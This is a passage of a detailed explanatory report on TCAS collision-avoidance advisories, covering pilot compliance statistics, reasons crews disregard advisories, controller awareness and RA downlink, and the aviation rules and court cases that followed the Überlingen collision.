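Michalski and Drozdowski also looked at how far apart the aircraft passed. They kept only encounters in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and in which the crew received a single RA. The seven crews who followed a climb or descend RA under method B passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of about 460 feet, compared with about 280 feet for the 26 who did not respond. One of the 26 passed only 24 feet above or below the other aircraft. One would expect crews who followed the RA to pass farther apart, but the groups are small.

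A rough calculation with the simulations by Espindle and colleagues gives a better idea of the cost. Their risk ratio for version 7.0 was 1.6 per cent when both crews responded and 9.9 per cent when one ignored its RA. If neither responds, TCAS gives no protection and the ratio is 100 per cent. Suppose each crew independently has a one in ten chance of not responding, which is about what method B found when it counts no response and opposite responses together. Then

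$$0.81 \times 1.6 + 0.18 \times 9.9 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 4.1 \text{ per cent}$$

This is two and a half times the figure for perfect crews, although TCAS would still prevent about 96 per cent of near collisions. Counting weak responses as good ones lowers the estimate, while counting crews who responded only after eight seconds as not responding raises it.

Crews have also failed to follow RAs in serious incidents. EUROCONTROL and controllers' organisations from across Europe reviewed 90 losses of separation in 2015. Seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those a crew had failed to follow an RA. The reviewers concluded that in both cases every safeguard had failed and only luck had prevented a collision. They put "TCAS RA not followed" on their list for special study, and it was still among Europe's top five operational risks when Michalski and Drozdowski wrote.

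### What pilots say they do

In a survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported that crews had not followed 15 per cent of RAs and had responded in the opposite direction to 6 per cent. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 questionnaire in which pilots had deliberately refused in 24.7 per cent of the cases where TCAS ordered a manoeuvre.

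The 15 per cent that pilots report is far below the 45 per cent of responses that fell short in radar data. But most of those crews moved in the right direction, and a pilot who eased into a climb at 800 feet per minute probably remembers following the RA. If weak and excessive responses count as following, the European radar figure for not following drops to about 10 per cent, close to what pilots report. The larger part of the problem may therefore be crews who mistakenly think they have complied.

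Pritchett and Hansman's longer report, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (1997), separates intentional from unintentional non-conformance. Non-conformance is unintentional when a crew misunderstands an order or cannot carry it out, which designers can address with clearer wording and testing. It is intentional when a crew understands the order and decides against it, and this needs a different remedy. Radar data cannot show which kind occurred.

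### Reasons for holding back

Pilots who do not follow an RA most often say that they had the other aircraft in sight. In the EUROCONTROL and IATA survey, this accounted for 45 per cent of the RAs that crews did not follow. A pilot watching the other aircraft can see it turn away a few seconds before TCAS detects the turn. But a pilot can also watch the wrong aircraft, or misjudge a closing path, as the 747's captain off Yaizu may have done when he pushed the nose down.

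If pilots disregarded advisories mainly because they could see the other aircraft, compliance should be worst at low altitude, where aircraft close more slowly and pilots can see each other for longer. Michalski and Drozdowski found crews disregarding climb orders at every height and took this as evidence against the usual belief, but their altitude figures do not settle the question. By method A, crews flew in the opposite direction on 30 per cent of climb orders below 10,000 feet and 9 per cent above. This difference fits the belief, but many low aircraft are descending to land, and method A counts a response as opposite even if the crew just need a few seconds to turn a descent into a climb. Method B found only four opposite responses to climb orders across all altitudes.

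A controller's clearance is another reason pilots do not follow an RA properly. FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body, names reluctance to leave a clearance and fear of the regulator's scrutiny afterwards as causes of delayed responses. Some pilots in the 1993 questionnaire had gone against an RA because they knew from the radio what the other aircraft was going to do. Reluctance to leave a clearance may also explain many of the weak responses to "Level off". Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that crews put off levelling until they reach the altitude the controller assigned. The radar data do not include what controllers said, so they cannot show how often a contrary instruction, like the one to the Tupolev's crew, affected the pilots' response.

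Surprise probably matters too, although none of these studies measured it directly. A pilot who gets a real RA once in nine years has five seconds to recognise it, take over from the autopilot and start a manoeuvre. The 24 crews in level flight who had not responded after eight seconds fit this explanation well, but they may instead have been looking out of the window for the other aircraft, and radar data cannot distinguish the two.

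The evidence for training is also indirect. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that the crew do not know about beforehand, because a pilot who expects an RA practises the manoeuvre but not the response to surprise. By method B, airline crews followed 59 per cent of their RAs and did nothing in 6 per cent, while business jet crews followed 40 per cent and did nothing in 16 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given 763 airline RAs and 185 from business aircraft. It may reflect airlines' generally more systematic training, but the two groups also use different airports and meet different traffic. Crews of aircraft registered in European and non-European countries performed about equally well.

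### Checking before obeying

Pritchett and Hansman studied what happens between an alert and a pilot's response. Pilots had to land on one of two closely spaced parallel runways while another aircraft approached the neighbouring runway and sometimes strayed across. In a first simulator experiment, a modified TCAS issued commands for avoidance manoeuvres. Losses of separation were significantly less frequent when the system was available, but pilots did not conform to the commands in 40 per cent of the approaches, and in those cases they lost separation more often.

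A second experiment examined how people judge the danger when they have to decide for themselves. The subjects' reactions fitted an intuitive rule of acting when the other aircraft enters the strip between the two approach paths, where neither aircraft should be. This rule takes little account of how fast the other aircraft is converging. An aircraft that drifts slowly into the strip may be harmless, while one that turns sharply is dangerous before it reaches the strip. Alerting logic that predicts collisions better will therefore sometimes give an alert when the pilot sees no reason for one, and give none when the pilot sees a reason.

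The third experiment tested whether a display could close this gap. Twelve people took part, none of them airline crew and three with no flying experience. Each flew 36 runs, covering all combinations of three displays, three alert conditions and four traffic scenarios. One display showed only the traffic, one also marked the strip, and one also drew the boundary that a better alerting rule, developed at MIT, was using at that moment. The alerts followed either the strip rule or the MIT rule, or there were no alerts.

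Without alerts, people reacted at about the time the rule on their display would have triggered one. With alerts from the strip rule, they reacted significantly closer to the alert when the display showed either rule than when it showed only traffic. With alerts from the MIT rule, they reacted fastest when the display showed the same rule, and their reactions were most scattered when it showed the strip. The last result was too variable to be statistically significant. The experimenters had told people to use their own judgement, so the experiment measured agreement with the alerts rather than obedience to them.

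The finding is relevant to TCAS because the traffic display shows crews the other aircraft's position and relative altitude, while the RA depends on the time to closest approach. In the head-on example, crews get the RA when the display shows the other aircraft almost nine miles away.

Pritchett and Hansman give several reasons why pilots check an advisory before following it. Pilots may fear that the system will miss a danger or order too small a manoeuvre, which is hard to rule out because the system acts so rarely. They may have seen it give false alarms. They may believe that it lacks information they have, such as the other aircraft's clearance, or they may simply trust their own reasoning more. When a pilot trusts the system and their own reasoning equally, Pritchett and Hansman consider the final action unpredictable.

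Checking an advisory before following it takes time, even when the pilot agrees with it. A pilot who checks is also treating an order as one more piece of information, so the system no longer works as its designers analysed it. The measured rate of non-conformance understates how often pilots check, because it doesn't count those who check and then obey.

### Pilots as players in a game

Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, build a model on the same observation. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots, each of whom has an RA, instrument readings and perhaps a view of the other aircraft. The equipment behaves according to fixed probabilities, while each pilot's choice depends on a utility, a number that expresses how good an outcome is for that pilot.

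Nobody can work through every possibility in a few seconds, so the simulated pilot considers only a handful of candidate manoeuvres. For each candidate $x$, the pilot imagines $M'$ ways in which the encounter might continue, given what he or she can observe, and averages their utility:

$$\hat{u}(x) = \frac{1}{M'} \sum_{k=1}^{M'} u(x, \omega_k)$$

where $\omega_k$ is the $k$-th imagined continuation. The pilot then picks the candidate with the highest average. With many candidates and many continuations, this pilot is perfectly rational. With only one candidate, the choice is a random draw from the manoeuvres that come to mind.

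To imagine how the encounter will continue, the pilot also has to guess what the other crew will do. Lee and Wolpert model this guess with "level-K" reasoning from experimental economics. A level 0 player follows some simple fixed pattern, a level 1 player assumes that the others are at level 0, and a level 2 player assumes that they are at level 1. In experiments with other games, people usually play between levels 1 and 2. Lee and Wolpert claim only that such models predict the behaviour of groups fairly well, not that pilots think this way.

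In this model, a pilot can depart from an RA without making an error. The RA is evidence, and a clear view of the other aircraft may outweigh it. False alarms affect the pilot's utility, since a pilot who has met many of them has less reason to value agreement with TCAS. A crew's beliefs about the other crew also matter in the model, a point the BFU raised about the Tupolev's instructor. A pilot who expects the other aircraft to continue as before may see little difference between climbing and descending.

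Lee and Wolpert chose the utilities and the level 0 behaviour before running their simulations, so the model does not show how much weight real pilots give to sight, instruments and the RA. The Boston figures motivated the work, but many different utilities could produce a mixture of full, partial and opposite responses.

### Trust and the "cry wolf" effect

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a widely used review, calls trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. Otherwise, people may trust the system too much and rely on it when they should not, or trust it too little and ignore it when it is right. Trust can lose its calibration through the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly to true alarms, or not at all, after many false ones. Fear of this effect had already helped to end the designs that preceded TCAS.

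It is hard to say what crews' trust in RAs should be based on. In the seconds after an RA, a crew needs to know whether obeying it is safer than following their own judgement. Simulations in which TCAS prevented some 300 near collisions for each one it induced suggest that it usually is. Trust can therefore be well calibrated even though most RAs turn out to have been unnecessary. Fewer than a hundred of the European RAs met Michalski and Drozdowski's conditions for a close encounter, about one in ten after allowing for the cases they had set aside. A crew who judged by these results would conclude that RAs hardly ever matter.

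Complaints about nuisance advisories, issued when there was no real danger of collision, go back to the system's first years. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that pilots broadly accepted TCAS but found some aspects unacceptable, and that some controllers wanted it disabled or restricted to TAs until its problems were solved. Nearly twenty years later, *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) noted that aviation organisations still wanted fewer RAs, particularly between aircraft passing with a normal 500 or 1,000 feet between them.

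*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest experimental evidence that false RAs can destroy trust. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each flew a desktop simulator for about half an hour and received repeated RAs with no aircraft nearby. Twenty-six switched TCAS from full alerting to a mode that gives only TAs or to standby. Those who switched to the TA-only mode did so after 4.5 RAs on average, and 11 pilots ended on standby. All but one pilot reported at least some distrust, and 22 would not have trusted TCAS again later in the flight.

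Three of the four who stayed on full alerting also thought the RAs were false, but they kept following them because they considered it riskier to go without RAs. The fourth did not know the TA-only mode existed.

The same pilots lost patience much faster with false ground warnings. Two thirds abandoned the landing at the first warning, but on the second attempt 11 of those 20 switched the warning system off and eight landed regardless. They could see where they were, whereas with TCAS they could never be sure that the reported aircraft was not there. False alarms seem to damage trust more when pilots can prove they are false.

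This is strong evidence about an extreme case. The pilots flew alone, knew the study concerned interference with aircraft systems, and received more RAs in half an hour than most pilots receive in a career. In ordinary service, a cry wolf effect would have to build up from perhaps one RA in a decade, although crews also get TAs more often.

The European data show little sign that nuisance advisories teach crews to disobey. If they did, crews should disobey most when they can tell that an RA is unnecessary, typically when it orders them to level off and they are about to do so anyway. But by method B, crews followed 63 per cent of level-off orders and only 31 per cent of orders to climb or descend. The comparison is imperfect because crews who already intended to level off had to change little to comply.

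Crews who have lost faith in RAs can also switch them off by setting TCAS to TA-only mode, as the pilots in Smith and colleagues' study did, but hardly any do so above 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 122,068 airline flights over two weeks and found TCAS in TA-only mode on 696 of them, or 0.6 per cent, excluding flight below 10,000 feet and periods shorter than five minutes. They thought most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. In some aircraft the setting persisted for days, which suggests an equipment fault.

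In questionnaires, pilots explain not following an advisory by saying that they could see the other aircraft or knew its clearance. These reasons suggest that they relied on knowledge of the situation more than they distrusted TCAS in general. A direct test of the cry wolf effect would compare how promptly crews respond with how many unnecessary alerts they have had before. Airlines hold the flight recordings needed for this test, but none of these studies had access to them.

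## What does the controller know while an advisory is being flown?

Unless the control centre receives RAs automatically, the controller learns of one only when a pilot reports it by radio or the aircraft's altitude changes unexpectedly on the radar screen. Both take time, and meanwhile the controller may be giving instructions to a crew that is already correctly following the RA.

### The radar picture and the conflict alert

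If TCAS tells a level aircraft to climb and the crew respond exactly as it assumes, the aircraft takes nearly 11 seconds to climb 100 feet. EUROCONTROL's *Study of Latency of RA Downlink* (2007) treats 100 feet as the smallest significant deviation, and assumes that a radar turns once every eight seconds for cruising traffic and every four near airports. If only one radar covers a cruising aircraft, the first reading to show the climb could come almost 19 seconds after the advisory, more than half of the 35-second warning time at that height.

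The STCA often sounds earlier, but it does not show what TCAS has ordered. *PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) analysed 180 incidents, mostly from France, Switzerland and Germany. The STCA sounded on average 26 seconds before the aircraft lost separation en route, and 20 seconds before near airports. Controllers gave their first instruction about ten seconds after the alert, and crews took roughly another ten to start the manoeuvre.

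These averages do not match the timing of TCAS alerts well. In the head-on example, the TA sounds about 28 seconds before the aircraft lose separation and the RA about 16 seconds before. With average timing, the STCA would sound two seconds after the TA, and the controller would start speaking at almost the same moment as the RA. That is only a few seconds later than the timing that led to collisions in the Überlingen simulations.

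Controllers' reaction times varied widely. Some acted before the alert, others acted long after it, and 14 per cent of alerts brought no reaction. The sample is also weighted towards serious incidents. When an aircraft drifts slowly sideways, the controller has minutes to act before any RA. Still, Aveneau and colleagues found some overlap between STCA and TCAS with every STCA setting they tried, and concluded that better settings alone could not remove it.

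TCAS orders only vertical manoeuvres, so a controller's instruction to turn does not contradict an RA. In the incidents, controllers mostly chose turns when the aircraft were converging quickly or were at the same altitude, and vertical instructions when one aircraft was due to level off 1,000 feet from another, a situation in which RAs are also common. In three incidents, a vertical instruction came immediately after an RA, and in two of these the crew responded late to the RA.

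### Waiting for the crew's report

ICAO's procedures ask crews to fly the manoeuvre first and report the RA as soon as their workload permits. The Boeing's crew over Überlingen took 23 seconds to report theirs. Estimates of how often crews report RAs differ widely. Aveneau and colleagues counted reports from 35 of 37 crews when only one aircraft had an RA, and from 55 of 70 when both did. Their sample was of incidents that someone had already reported, which inflates the rate. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48 per cent of RAs to climb or descend, and half of the reports came within 16 seconds. The lower rate is probably closer to everyday practice.

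For its latency study, EUROCONTROL had the research company QinetiQ model the delays before a controller learns of an RA, including those caused by the pilots' reaction time and a busy radio frequency. The model drew each delay at random for five million encounters per scenario. On average, the controller learned of the RA 29 seconds after it sounded, and in about 15 per cent of encounters the controller never found out. Near airports, when the aircraft were on a collision course, the controller found out on average 11 seconds after they had passed each other, and only 24 per cent of controllers knew in time.

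These calculations use assumed delays and depend heavily on how often pilots report and how long their messages take. If crews report only half of their climb and descend RAs, the actual situation may be worse.

### Pilots and controllers in the same encounter

Most TCAS simulations involve either pilots or controllers. Cabon, Rome and colleagues (2005) put both in the same simulation in *Human Factors Issues of TCAS*. Ten Airbus pilots, in crews of two, flew a simplified A320 simulator with real TCAS software while ten controllers handled the traffic using radar screens and paper strips. Two experts flew the surrounding aircraft, and the controllers could not tell which aircraft had real crews.

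Each of the five groups went through four scenarios of 10 to 15 minutes. In the first, nobody knew that the study was about TCAS. The other three recreated real incidents, and the controllers had to make certain mistakes on purpose to cause the conflict. The researchers filmed the pilots and controllers, recorded heart rates, and played the recordings back to them together in the afternoon.

The 20 runs produced 37 RAs, counting changes to earlier ones. The TA lasted from 2 to 38 seconds, and one RA came without a TA. Most participants had not realised the warning time could vary so much. With two seconds' notice, a crew cannot complete the usual preparation, in which the captain announces who has control and switches off the display's normal flying guidance.

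Stress rose in both the crew and the controller, but at different moments. In the one example that Cabon and colleagues published in detail, the heart rate of the pilot who was not flying rose to about 80 per cent above its resting reference when the first RAs came, then fell even though more RAs followed. The controller's heart rate rose after the STCA and peaked, at over 60 per cent above the reference, only after the crew had reported the RA and the near miss. In another run, a crew who had just dealt with several RAs missed a new TA and had difficulty recognising it even on the video.

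Messages between pilots and controllers were often unclear. Before any resolution advisory (RA), pilots used phrases such as "traffic TCAS", which a controller could mistake for an RA report, or "we've got a visual TCAS", which could mean that they had seen the aircraft or only its symbol on the TCAS display. The standard phrases at the time covered only climbs and descents, so some pilots reported "TCAS descend" for an "Adjust vertical speed" RA, even though the aircraft could still be climbing.

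After the first scenario, the researchers asked each participant whether the two sides had seen the situation the same way. Of 19 recorded answers, 11 were no, seven were "don't know" and one was yes. Most controllers did not know how TCAS presents its alerts in the cockpit, and the crews did not know how the STCA worked or how often the radar picture refreshes. The pilots who were flying didn't try to understand the conflict. One said, "You cannot react according to what you understand."

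In the five runs where controllers were working normally, they gave two clearances to crews with an RA, and both crews followed them. Neither clearance caused harm. One controller thought the conflict was over, and the other's clearance happened to agree with the RA, though a later RA could have contradicted that clearance. Both controllers knew the rule against such clearances, but they were trying to keep the aircraft away from a third one.

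Cabon and colleagues identify two periods when the controller is uninformed. The first runs from the RA to the crew's report of it. The second runs from "Clear of conflict" to the crew's report that they are returning to their clearance, and during it the controller believes the crew are still following TCAS. Five crews are too few to show how often either period leads to a wrong instruction.

### Sending the advisory to the ground

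RA downlink closes most of the first gap by sending the RA to the controller's screen without involving the pilot. The TCAS computer passes the RA to the aircraft's transponder. A Mode S radar, a modern type that interrogates each aircraft individually, can collect it from there on its next rotation, or the transponder can broadcast it immediately to a network of ground receivers in a message called an extended squitter.

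The latency study compared both methods with having no downlink. The figures below assume typical coverage and a screen that shows the RA as soon as it arrives. A screen that refreshes only every 4.5 seconds adds about two seconds.

| | No downlink | Mode S near airports | Mode S en route | Extended squitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA appears on the screen (average) | – | 3.4 s | 4.1 s | 2.3 s |
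| Controller understands it (average) | 29 s | 7.5 s | 8.2 s | 6.5 s |
| 95 per cent of controllers understand it within | never reached | 9.8 s | 11.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Controller knows before either aircraft has moved 100 feet | 37–40% | 95% | 92% | 99% |

More than half of the remaining delay is the time the controller takes to notice and understand the symbol. Near airports, by the model's estimate, Mode S downlink could prevent 83 per cent of the instructions that controllers unaware of an RA would otherwise give to aircraft on a collision course. In the more common encounters where the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, it could prevent about a third, because the RA is often over before the message can help.

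Downlink is mainly a way to keep controllers from interfering. It is much less useful for correcting a crew, because the controller would have to see the RA, notice that the aircraft was moving the wrong way, find a free frequency and persuade the pilots, all before closest approach. In the model this worked in 5 per cent of encounters near airports and 12 per cent en route.

Downlink also cannot help before the RA exists. The transponder does not send TAs, so a controller who speaks during the TA has no warning that an RA is coming. Downlink therefore could not have stopped the controller's first order at Überlingen, and he repeated that order at about the time when the average controller in the model would just have understood the message. Downlink would have helped most clearly ten seconds later, before he turned to the Airbus, when a display could have shown him that the Boeing's crew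 had an RA to descend.

### Controllers try it out

The BFU recommended developing RA downlink, as a Danish accident board had suggested in 2001 after an incident in Copenhagen. EUROCONTROL began its feasibility study, FARADS, in 2003. In a first experiment that November, 30 controllers from ten European centres watched replays of traffic with RAs shown on the screen, without being able to intervene. Most liked the idea, but tests showed no clear improvement in how well they understood the situation.

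In the main experiment (EUROCONTROL, *RADE-2A Experimental Report*, 2007), 12 controllers from four centres handled simulated traffic in real time. They worked in pairs, with one talking to the aircraft and the other planning. Half of the 48 runs used RA downlink, which marked the aircraft's label with an arrow for an upward or downward RA and a bar for a limit on vertical speed. The experimenters played the pilots and reported the RA either at once or only after "Clear of conflict".

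Controllers gave two clearances that contradicted an RA, both in runs without downlink. This is weak evidence that downlink prevents such clearances, because both would fall in that half of the runs about one time in four even if downlink made no difference. The evidence is weaker still because in one case the controller already knew about the RA. The crew had reported their climb RA after 17 seconds, and he replied by telling them to descend because the climb was taking them towards a third aircraft. TCAS had also detected the third aircraft and later ordered a descent itself.

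The other run is better evidence for downlink. TCAS issued a climb advisory to a level aircraft because another was climbing fast towards the level below. The advisory took the level aircraft towards a third aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The controller saw the climb without knowing the reason and told the crew to stay at their level.

In all four cases from the two simulation studies, the controller was protecting an aircraft from a third one. A controller who can see the RA still has that problem, and the best solution is usually to move the third aircraft rather than the one with the RA. The experiment did not show that downlink helped with this. Eight runs with downlink and eight without led to a further loss of separation, always involving an aircraft that had just had an RA.

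Other results were mixed. On a ten-question memory test, controllers with downlink remembered the conflict better when a pilot's or controller's mistake had caused it, but not when the cause was a fast climb or descent before levelling off. Supporters expect downlink to improve traffic information, but controllers gave it in only five runs with downlink, compared with 12 without. Perhaps they took the symbol as a sign to stay off the radio. EUROCONTROL had feared that controllers would fixate on the RA and neglect other aircraft, and found no evidence of this. But the test used routine pilot requests, which controllers handled correctly and promptly more than 80 per cent of the time in either condition, so it was unlikely to detect a small effect.

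The controllers gave the display an average usefulness rating of 3.6 out of 5, and seven of the 12 said it had confused them at least once. Two found the bar misleading because it suggested level flight. One pair pointed out that a warning normally means a controller should act, while this one means they should not. In *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems*, Brooker argues for keeping the information as simple as possible, preferably on a type of display that controllers already use.

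### Why many controllers object

The pilots' federation, IFALPA, was an early supporter of downlink. In *ACAS Improvements* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference a year after Überlingen, it asked for measures that would let controllers see an aircraft's current RA status. The argument for downlink is that a controller who knows about an RA is less likely to contradict it.

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, opposes sending any TCAS advisories to the ground. *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea*, an article in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, lists the conditions under which IFATCA would accept downlink if regulators made it compulsory. They include clear legal responsibilities for controllers, no delay, compatibility with ground alerts and very few nuisance or false indications.

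Under ICAO's rules, the controller's duties change when the pilot reports an RA or the aircraft departs from its clearance, but not when an RA symbol appears on the controller's screen. A controller who sees an RA that the crew have not reported may therefore feel bound both to keep out and to keep separating the aircraft. This is worse if the crew ignore the RA, as the Tupolev's did, because the screen would show an upward arrow beside a descending aircraft and the controller would have only seconds to decide whether to speak. In the experiment, controllers disagreed about whether responsibility should pass to the pilots when the symbol appears or only when the pilots report the RA.

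Reliability is a more practical objection. Aveneau and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the RA messages that radars had received were empty, a known fault. Software can discard empty messages, but a display that sometimes shows an RA the crew do not have could lead a controller to stop helping an aircraft that needs it. Messages can also be delayed, so the screen may briefly show the old direction after a reversal. SKYbrary points out that other radar information is delayed too, but an arrow pointing the wrong way could mislead a controller more than an altitude that is a few seconds old.

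EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), the project's closing summary, concluded that downlink was technically feasible and might improve safety, but that the data were insufficient to show by how much. The project's safety assessors expected a net benefit if designers met certain requirements. They relied largely on expert opinion, and saw no easy remedy for false messages, RAs that require no change of path, or radio reports that contradict the screen. One of the expert groups advising EUROCONTROL declined to support early introduction.

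According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), later simulations at Langen in Germany again showed that downlinking RAs to controllers was workable, but they could not reproduce authentic RAs and did not settle questions about procedures, safety or display design.

Some air traffic control providers adopted RA downlink anyway. Commercial control-room systems have offered it since the late 2000s, and SKYbrary reports, without naming the countries, that several providers display RAs, with varying detail and procedures. As of April 2015, ICAO had no provisions for such displays, and the British regulator had asked the country's provider not to use the function, although its systems included it. A crew flying from one country to another may therefore pass from a controller who can see their RAs to one who can't, with no indication in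 the cockpit of which controllers can.

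## What do the rules say, and who has been held responsible?

When the two aircraft collided over Überlingen, no international procedure required a crew to follow an RA. ICAO introduced that requirement in 2003, and courts in several countries spent the following years deciding who was responsible for the collision.

Most of the relevant rules are in two ICAO manuals. PANS-OPS (Doc 8168) covers procedures for crews, and PANS-ATM (Doc 4444) covers procedures for controllers. The Annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, rank above these manuals. States turn the Annexes into national law.

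### What the texts left open in 2002

The BFU reprinted the PANS-OPS wording in force on the night of the collision, which described RAs as information "intended to assist pilots" and preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to resolve a conflict. Crews who followed an RA had to deviate no more than necessary, return promptly to their clearance and tell the controller. But PANS-OPS did not require crews to follow an RA, and it did not cover a contrary instruction from a controller.

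Annex 10 was firmer. Pilots had to avoid manoeuvres opposite to the sense of an RA, especially when both aircraft had the system. But this was guidance in an attachment to a volume on radar and collision avoidance equipment, which few pilots would have had reason to open. In a 2002 letter, ICAO drew its member states' attention to the passage.

Regional and national texts filled the gap differently. A 1998 leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities advised that a pilot with conflicting orders "should" follow the RA. Ladkin notes that the British regulator had said it preferred "should" to "shall" because it wanted to leave captains some discretion for the rare cases where obeying would make matters worse. Germany's official handbook for pilots, which applied over Überlingen, let a crew disregard an RA if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they need not deviate. An FAA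 circular of October 2001 made a similar exception, but added that a crew who did not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation".

After the accident, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, European officials insisted that under the rules pilots had to obey the airborne system and ignore the controller, while Russian officials insisted that pilots were expected to weigh both and then decide. ICAO's training objectives supported the European position, advising pilots to follow the RA in such a conflict, but PANS-OPS supported the Russian one, leaving the decision to the captain.

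The rules left less room for judgement than the Russian officials implied. Annex 10, the German handbook and the Tupolev's own manual all ruled out flying against an RA. Ladkin argues that, once the exceptions are included, descending was the only decision consistent with everything the crew had to follow, because they could see the Boeing and were therefore free to disregard the RA. But the German exception allowed them only to stay at 36,000 feet, and if they had done so, the Boeing would have passed beneath them.

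### What ICAO changed

The BFU sent ICAO its recommendation that crews obey RAs even against a controller's instruction on 1 October 2002, well before its final report. ICAO (2003) reported wide support among states for new rules. In March 2003 its Council adopted a change to Annex 6, applicable from 27 November, that required airlines' operations manuals to cover use of the system and training for it. PANS-OPS also changed, through Amendment 12 (EUROCONTROL, 2003). Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) describes the result as a clarification that crews must comply with RAs at once, even against a controller's instruction, but the change also substantially reduced the captain's discretion.

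The current European rule is SERA.11014, part of the Standardised European Rules of the Air. Britain kept the rule after leaving the European Union, and the table uses the British text, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

| | ICAO texts in 2002 | European rule now |
|---|---|---|
| Following the RA | No duty to follow | Follow at once, unless this would endanger the aircraft |
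| Contrary instruction from the controller | Not covered | Follow the RA |
| Flying against the RA | "Must be avoided", in guidance on equipment | Forbidden |
| Controller must stop changing the aircraft's path | When the pilot reports a manoeuvre caused by an RA | When the pilot reports an RA |
| Controller may change it again | When the pilot reports returning to the clearance | When the pilot reports "clear of conflict" |
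| Controller's responsibility for separation ends | When the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the RA | Then, or when the pilot reports an RA |

The European rule makes no exception for a crew who can see the other aircraft. ICAO warns crews in its amended procedures that what they see may mislead them, particularly at night. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, goes further and calls for training crews always to follow an RA, even if they believe they have identified the intruder. The lack of an exception may affect more encounters than the rule about controllers, because pilots most often say they didn't follow an RA because they had the other aircraft in sight.

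In 2004 the BFU asked ICAO to forbid crews to manoeuvre against an RA or to "maintain a vertical rate in the opposite sense". The Tupolev was already starting to descend when its RA came, so its crew could have argued that they had merely continued the descent. SERA.11014 lacks the BFU's phrase, but it requires crews to follow the RA immediately, which has the same effect.

### Who must do what, and when

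EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin* stresses that only an RA, not a TA, authorises crews to leave the path the controller has assigned. When an RA sounds, the European rule requires crews to follow it and, if it takes them off their clearance, to tell the controller as soon as their workload permits. They must comply with any later changes to the RA and deviate no more than it requires. When the conflict is over, they must promptly return to their clearance and tell the controller they are doing so.

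Since November 2007, a crew's first report of an RA has been "TCAS RA", without the direction of the manoeuvre. A crew that cannot follow an instruction because of an RA answers "Unable, TCAS RA". Including the direction would help a controller who wants to move a third aircraft, but a fixed phrase is quicker to say and harder to get wrong.

A controller's permission to give instructions and responsibility for separation change at different moments. The controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path from when the crew report an RA until they report "clear of conflict". Responsibility for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre can end before the RA report, when the aircraft leaves its clearance. It returns after the "clear of conflict" report. The controller must first acknowledge a report that the crew are back on their clearance, or acknowledge that they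 are returning to it and give them a new one, which they must also acknowledge. Until then, the controller may give the crew instructions after "clear of conflict" without being responsible for the separation that those instructions affect.

Under the rules at the time, the controller at Überlingen stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft a few seconds after the RAs, when the Boeing started down, but he had no means of knowing it. He was still free to repeat his order to the Tupolev, because nobody had reported an RA. Even if he had heard the Boeing's report, the ban would have covered only the Boeing, since the Tupolev's crew never reported their RA. The present wording would lead to the same result, because it protects a crew from interference only after they have reported an RA.

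The FAA's 2001 circular divided responsibilities slightly differently. Controllers were not to "knowingly" contradict an RA, and they remained responsible for assisting the deviating aircraft, on request, until the crew had reported that the conflict was over and had either returned to their altitude or acknowledged new instructions.

### Exceptions and the captain's authority

Pilots must follow an RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's amended procedures also give stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over RAs. This order makes sense because the collision an RA warns of would probably not happen anyway, while an aircraft that stalls or is about to hit a hillside is in danger whatever the other aircraft does.

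A crew that receives a "climb" RA near the aircraft's maximum altitude may be unable to reach the required vertical speed. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL's advice after Überlingen was to "climb at least a little, but do not descend opposite to the RA". The European rule also requires crews to keep the system in a mode that gives RAs, except when an abnormal procedure or limited performance calls for TAs only.

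The captain still has final responsibility after the amendments. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, nothing in the rules relieves the captain of the responsibility for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on RAs. Annex 2 contained nearly the same sentence in 2002. This responsibility is harder to reconcile with a duty to obey the RA than with the old PANS-OPS, but the two can be reconciled. Captains could once weigh the RA against the controller's order and follow whichever was more convincing. Now they must justify disobeying an RA by a danger in obeying it, and a controller's conflicting instruction is no longer enough.

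The difference would have mattered off Yaizu. Today the 747's captain could still cite his fear of stalling, but only under the safety exception, and that fear is a weaker ground than a stall warning.

### Criminal courts

The Zurich controller never stood trial. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him at his home, and a Zurich court sentenced the man to eight years in prison. In August 2006 prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. SKYbrary lists them as three managers, the maintenance project leader, a technician, a supervisor, a system manager and the controller who had gone to rest. The case went to the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, by agreement with the German prosecutor.

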